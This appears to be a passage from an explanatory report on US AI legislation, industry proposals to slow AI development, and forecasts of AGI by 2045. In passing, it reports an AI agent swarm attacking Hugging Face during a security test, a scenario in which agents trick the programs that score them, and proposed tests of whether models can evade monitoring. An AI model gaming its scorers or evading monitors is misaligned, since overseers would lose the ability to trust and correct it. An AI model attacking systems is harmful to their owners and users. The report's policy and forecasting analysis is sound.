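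| Proposal | Who would test models | Power to block a model | Power to limit growth in capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Yes | No |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Yes, and every advanced model needs approval before release | No |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Yes |

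Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let a federal AI centre limit how fast companies increase AI capabilities, or the inputs they use to develop them. The centre could also require human oversight of research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

A limit of this kind could matter far more than any subsidy. If the centre allowed effective compute only to double each year from 2027, it would grow about 260,000-fold by 2045. At today's pace, that growth would take just over five years. The draft doesn't propose that rate, and the limit would have to stay in force for eighteen years.

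Most of the bill's measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If the time horizon in METR's tests kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times in that period, from a working week to more than half a year. But the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

Other members of Congress have proposed narrower or more drastic measures, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban "superintelligence". Their definition includes systems that match human cognitive performance, so the bill would also ban AGI.

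The politics of state laws has also shifted. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the June draft that led to the original FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and could make dangerous models harder to block than they are today.

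### The White House accord and the November elections

The only current federal commitments are voluntary. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

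A company that missed the deadline would break its promise but would not break the law. The government still has informal influence. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles new models.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, an Italian news report, notes that the new majority makes an AI law more likely but that Trump can veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so many Republicans would have to vote against him.

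Some Republican voters might welcome more regulation. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Americans will elect a president five times before 2045, so a forecast to that year can't treat the policy of 2026 as permanent.

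### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Calls for a slowdown now also come from the companies moving fastest. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI's growing role in building its successors could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test in July, and Amodei fears that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

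He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argues, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
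- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all expressed support, though they may not have meant the same thing. Elon Musk said that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back capabilities would delay products but leave the date of the first AGI almost unchanged.

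In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls for a law based on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait.

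If a new generation now takes four months and depends entirely on help from the one before, a 90-day wait would extend that to seven months. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the older model. If AI cut the time per generation to two weeks, the same wait would limit the company to three or four generations a year instead of 26. The rule would therefore have little effect on ordinary progress but would greatly slow explosive growth, in which each generation takes less time than the last.

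Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself and postponing its next pretraining run. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur.

Outsiders have no good way to check either measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Anthropic's popular products also came out on schedule. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the company that is winning the race help set its rules. Less than two months after the first essay, METR reported that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace of development. Evaluators with real access would answer much of this criticism, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier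 Essay*, judges that the labs have so far given them less access than promised.

### A shared limit on pretraining loss

Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure progress, and OpenAI has proposed using pretraining loss. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on a level of loss that none of them will pass until they can monitor AI behaviour better. They would then agree on the next level.

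Pachocki argues that surprising abilities tend to appear as loss falls. OpenAI's models began producing major new mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he has not named a first limit or a date.

Anthropic's Kaplan welcomes the data but doubts that loss can serve as the main limit, because it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's history supports him. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models.

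Kaplan also expects companies to game any single number, and warns that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. According to IT之家, he would combine several checks, including tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic already publishes one such measure. Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

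Pachocki concedes the point about reinforcement learning and adds that different companies' losses aren't yet comparable. The proposals are compatible because a regulator could use loss as an early warning and test the finished model separately.

### What counts as support for AI

Trump wrote in September that strict regulation could drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the idea that AI will take over the world a hoax. A milder concern about regulation is that officials will write detailed rules before anyone understands the risks. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, takes this concern seriously but warns that waiting for mature knowledge could take decades. He suggests adopting rough safety practices early and revising them often.

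Safety work itself seems to slow AI research only slightly. In one week of July, Anthropic used 6% of its research computing for safety, Infobae reports. If a law made it use 12%, the computing left for other research would fall by about 6%. At the present growth rate of effective compute, that would set research back once, by about ten days. Even if safety work used half of the research computing, the setback would be about three months. Waiting for approval would cause a longer delay, particularly if a regulator had too few staff.

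People who favour stronger rules reply that a serious accident would delay AI far more than the rules would. They usually compare AI to nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US regulator approved no new reactor construction until 2012. Orders had already collapsed before the accident because of rising costs and weaker demand for electricity, so fear explains only part of the pause. Still, a similar reaction to an AI disaster could stall progress for most of the time left before 2045. By that standard, rules that delayed AI by a few weeks a year would help its progress overall if they made a major accident even moderately less likely. Nobody has shown how much the proposed rules would reduce that chance.

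### Rivalry between states

A country that slows down alone risks losing its lead. If American labs moved at half speed while Chinese labs kept their present pace, a lead of six to 12 months would disappear in one to two years. By then, the slowdown would have delayed AI progress by only six to 12 months. But Chinese labs might slow down too, because they would have less to copy.

Amodei wants to protect the American lead with export controls so that the United States has room to slow down. thezvi notes that he supports three bills on the subject. One of them, the Chip Security Act, is meant to make exported chips easier to locate.

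China sees the same plan as a way to hold it back. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Trump answered the call for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins". Export controls thus make it safer for the United States to slow down alone but harder to persuade China to join in. The two governments have agreed on steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but does not limit development.

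### Verifying a slowdown

Any agreement to slow AI would need inspectors who could find the computers used to train it. Satellite images show the largest data centres, and chips that transmit their location would help inspectors find smuggled chips. But a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs less than a tenth of the power of the largest site, and from outside, training looks much like running models for customers.

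Inspectors would therefore also need access to the companies' computing records and staff. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the officials whom regulators place inside banks. Six METR researchers have had such a role at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico. The United States and China seem much less likely to let each other's inspectors into their leading labs, which hold military and commercial secrets.

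A limit on training runs would become harder to verify every year as training methods improved. Suppose AGI would take a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods, and governments banned all runs above 10²⁶. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a permitted run could produce AGI in a little over six years. It would probably take longer, because having less computing would slow the search for better methods. But governments would have to lower the limit repeatedly to make it last until 2045, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller data centres. Governments could therefore probably delay AGI by several years more easily than they could keep everyone from building it until 2045.

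## Putting a probability on AGI by 2045

The probability of AGI by 2045 depends on how policy combines with money, chips, electricity and methods. For example, a law that delays AI by a few years matters a great deal if AGI would otherwise arrive in 2043, but very little if it would otherwise arrive in 2030. Some forecasters calculate a date from trends in compute. Others poll researchers or skilled forecasters and let each person decide what to assume. A few list everything AGI needs and multiply the probability of each, which has produced some of the lowest estimates.

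### Dates calculated from compute

In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report became the best-known model of this kind.

Nobody knows how much compute such a system needs, so Cotra based several guesses on biology. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds. All animal brains over evolution may have performed about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to guesses in between, based on how much training a neural network the size of a brain might need.

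She then projected what developers could afford. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, better methods to halve the compute needed every two to three years, and spending on the largest run to double every two years from 2025. At these rates, effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), gives her median date as around 2050.

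Cotra was about right on chip prices, since Epoch AI has measured almost the same rate. But spending has grown and methods have improved much faster than she assumed. Effective compute now grows tenfold in about 11 months, while her rates imply that this would take two and a half years. In 2022 she moved her median forecast to 2040, and Sarma and colleagues report that later analysts who put newer trends into such models get dates around 2030.

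Her range can also be compared with the slowest growth path to 2045. The largest training run known in July 2026 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If methods have improved threefold a year since 2020, matching that run with 2020 methods would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. On the slowest path, this figure would grow between 73 million-fold and 2.5 billion-fold by 2045, to between 10³⁷ and 10³⁹ FLOP. That is more than the compute needed under most of her guesses, but less than under the evolutionary one.

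The weakest part of Cotra's forecast is its guesses about how much compute it would take to train AGI. One guess was the amount a human brain uses in a lifetime, but GPT-4 used more than that and wasn't AGI. Cotra had given that guess little weight, so this doesn't refute her forecast, but nothing since has shown which of the larger guesses is right, if any. Her model also dates AGI by the size of a single training run, which has become a poorer guide to a model's ability.

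Tom Davidson's 2023 model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, added the effect of AI on the pace of AI research. He found that AI could go from slightly speeding up research to replacing researchers within a few years, under a wide range of assumptions. The result depends heavily on how easily AI can substitute for researchers. The model also ties automation to the compute behind the largest models, so it shares some of the weakness of Cotra's approach. Forecasts from newer models of this feedback change quickly with new evidence. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

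### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys come from the research group AI Impacts. For the 2023 round, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. They asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the answers don't account for the possibility of wars and similar disasters. Respondents made their own assumptions about money, chips and data, and the results don't show what these were.

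Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which they saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reaching a milestone, and others for the probability of reaching it by fixed years. The second wording usually produces later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing effects shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years.

The choice of milestone matters far more. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116.

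Those answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. At least one of the dates must be far from what researchers believe. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of tests, while "occupation" makes them think of surgeons and plumbers. Both milestones include physical work, so both are harder than AGI.

AI Impacts collected responses for its latest survey round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the dates from all four rounds.

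| Survey | 50% chance of machines doing every task | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The date for all occupations also moved earlier, to 2098, but the two milestones are still 56 years apart. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 answers, and only 10% of the researchers it invited replied. Staff at the leading labs are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less than they used to. The answers also predate reasoning models' biggest successes and all of the 2026 proofs.

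An older criticism of AGI forecasts is that people put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The AI Impacts surveys don't fit that pattern, since the predicted wait for AGI has shrunk by 27 years over an eight-year period. The latest prediction does fall within the 15-to-25-year range, though, so the next survey will be more informative than this one.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes a more recent but much smaller poll of 103 AI researchers, which Cybernews conducted in October. About 22% said AGI already exists and another 44% expected it within five years, yet 52% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore believe both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years. The sample is too small to support many conclusions about the field.

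### Forecasting platforms and expert panels

On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and are scored for accuracy, the median forecast date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions. But its questions need criteria that someone can check, so they set a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do. Real-money prediction markets have a further problem with distant dates, because few people want to tie up money for decades.

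The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. Under the institute's definition, AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It must also be commercially available, and more than half of the panel must agree that such a system exists.

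The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, the overall probability doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

The panel gave no figure for 2045, but a straight line between its dates for 25% and 50% gives 39% by then. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance, so the overall probability by 2045 is 31%. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and their median date on that assumption was 2047, which implies slightly less than 40% by 2045. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given only about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050.

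Similar straight-line estimates make the other forecasts roughly comparable.

| Forecast | Milestone | Chance by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | about 55% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task | about 46% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation | about 14% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Every task | slightly over 50% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Outperforms strong professionals, at limited cost | about 31% |
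| Superforecasters, 2026 | Same as expert panel | slightly under 40% |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | Metaculus's own, easier test | well over 50% |

All of these milestones except Metaculus's are more demanding than human-level performance across most cognitive tasks. The same people would probably give AGI, defined that way, a higher chance.

### How the forecasters have done so far

We can't yet check forecasts for 2045, but we can check shorter-term predictions from some of the same groups. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of them. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18.

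The expert panel's forecasts for METR's tests may already be out of date. In spring, the median expert expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. During the survey, METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos could succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just over three hours. If this 80% horizon has since doubled every 3.6 months, as the 50% horizon has, it passed eight hours around October 2026.

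People who expected fast AI progress have forecast it quite well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports on a group whose median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. The group's combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the group as similar to junior AI professionals who worry about AI's dangers, so it doesn't represent forecasters in general.

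These results are a reason to move the slower groups' dates earlier, but they don't establish by how much. Benchmarks, time horizons and revenue all rose for much the same reasons, so they count as fewer than three independent tests. Forecasters who are right about the next 18 months can still be wrong about the 2030s, when spending can't keep growing as it does now.

### Scenarios that have no probabilities

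Some organisations describe possible futures without saying how likely each is. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out four in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, and called them all plausible on the evidence available up to October 2025. The outcome depends on whether the recent drivers of progress keep growing and keep working.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What could lead to it |
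|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does some tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human help | Larger training runs stop helping, or data and funding run out |
| Progress slows | Does clearly specified tasks that take hours or days | Money, chips or electricity grow more slowly and methods don't make up for it |
| Progress continues | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Inputs and methods keep improving at about recent rates |
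| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | AI takes over much of AI research |

The first two scenarios have held up poorly, at least for software. The best models already finish tasks that take people about a working week, and at METR's latest doubling time they would finish month-long tasks by mid-2027. But the OECD's third scenario covers professional work in general, including work that no computer can score, and models are much further from doing all of that.

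*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a stall in more detail. In it, the largest models use well over 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, but good data runs short, AI agents learn to trick the programs that score them, and investors withdraw. In 2026, Anthropic instead advanced the frontier with smaller training runs than the scenario describes, and investment approached $1 trillion. The scenario could still come true later, but a shortage of data alone hasn't been enough to cause it.

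RAND's simulations to 2045 assume whether AGI arrives, so they are not forecasts of it. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares two imaginary economies. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI can replace workers and researchers, and companies can copy it as needed. He ran a model of economic growth many times with different values for its uncertain inputs, such as how much compute each AI agent needs.

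On average, Agent World's economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's and was three to four times as large by 2045. A few runs with explosive growth pulled up the average. The median difference was 2.6 points a year, which compounds to an economy about 1.7 times as large over twenty years. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster because compute was scarce and the agents used it inefficiently.

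The simulations therefore show how much AGI might be worth if it arrived and worked safely, without large transition costs. A payoff of this size could justify investment that present revenue can't. The simulations don't estimate the probability of Agent World, and Sytsma says the scenarios aren't predictions.

### Multiplying the conditions

A forecaster can also list what AGI requires, give each requirement a probability and multiply the probabilities. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less.

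| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
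| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Most of the individual numbers look moderate, and seven of the ten are 60% or higher.

Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, a term the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined. His example was a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance came to about 2%, but he won the nomination. Someone who survives the first three stages is a stronger candidate than he seemed at the start, so his chance at the fourth should be higher.

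Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of this objection and meant each probability to assume that all the earlier conditions had been met, which makes the arithmetic correct. But it is difficult to fully imagine a world in which they have been met. The 46% for the fifth condition assumes that AGI already exists, learns faster than people and costs less than $25 an hour. Companies would then have an enormous incentive to build chip factories, so 46% looks low unless the remaining time is very short.

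The 16% for cost lowers the result more than any other number. That probability also depends on when the algorithms arrive. If the first AGI cost $1 million an hour to run and the price fell fourfold a year, it would cost less than $25 an hour within eight years. At that rate, an AGI built in 2033 would comfortably meet the cost condition by 2045, but one built in 2041 would still be too expensive.

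The paper's definition of AGI accounts for much of its remaining pessimism. A system could perform at human level across most cognitive tasks without cheap robots, a $25 running cost or a massive expansion of chip production. Without those three conditions, the paper's own estimates imply a probability of about 9%. Also dropping the requirement that AGI learn faster than people raises it to about 23%.

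Most of the disasters covered by the derailment conditions would delay AI rather than stop it. A slump in investment like the one after 2000 might delay AGI by two to four years, which could push it past 2045 if it were otherwise due in 2042, but not if it were due in 2035. The probability for each of these conditions should therefore be the chance of avoiding a delay long enough to miss the deadline, which is higher than the chance of avoiding the disaster.

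Multiplying the probabilities of each condition helps because people tend to overestimate the chance that many things will all go right, and listing the conditions makes them consider each one. The method gives poor results when forecasters include conditions AGI doesn't strictly need, or treat linked conditions as independent.

### How much the links matter

Suppose AGI by 2045 depends on five conditions, each with an 80% chance:

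- AI revenue keeps growing.
- Investors keep paying for expansion.
- Chip makers and power companies keep up.
- Researchers find any abilities that today's models lack.
- Governments don't impose a lasting limit.

If each of the five conditions has an 80% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If either all of them hold or none do, the chance is 80%.

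The first three conditions are linked. Investors lend against expected revenue, and chip makers build factories when they trust that orders will last. Suppose investors are 95% likely to keep investing if revenue grows but only 20% likely if it doesn't, and chip supply depends on investment in the same way. Each condition has an 80% chance on its own, but the chance that all three hold is 72%, compared with 51% if they were independent.

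| How the conditions are linked | All five hold | At least four hold |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 33% | 74% |
| Revenue, investment and chips closely linked | 46% | 75% |
| Revenue, investment and chips stand or fall together | 51% | 77% |
| All five stand or fall together | 80% | 80% |

The right-hand column hardly changes, so the links make little difference if AGI can arrive with any one condition unmet. The forecast then depends mostly on whether each condition is necessary, and some may not be. Better methods could make up for flat spending, particularly if AI does the research. But no amount of money can replace a missing ability that AGI needs. If the ability condition must hold but one of the other four may fail, the probability is 66% in the independent case.

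The ability condition is also linked to the other conditions. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the experiments that might uncover what is missing. A shortage can also help a little, as when OpenAI turned towards reinforcement learning because it lacked chips.

Policy probably works in the opposite direction. Governments have much more reason to limit AI that is close to replacing researchers than AI that is stalling. If the chance of avoiding a lasting limit falls from 80% to 70% when the other four conditions hold, the 46% in the table drops to 40%.
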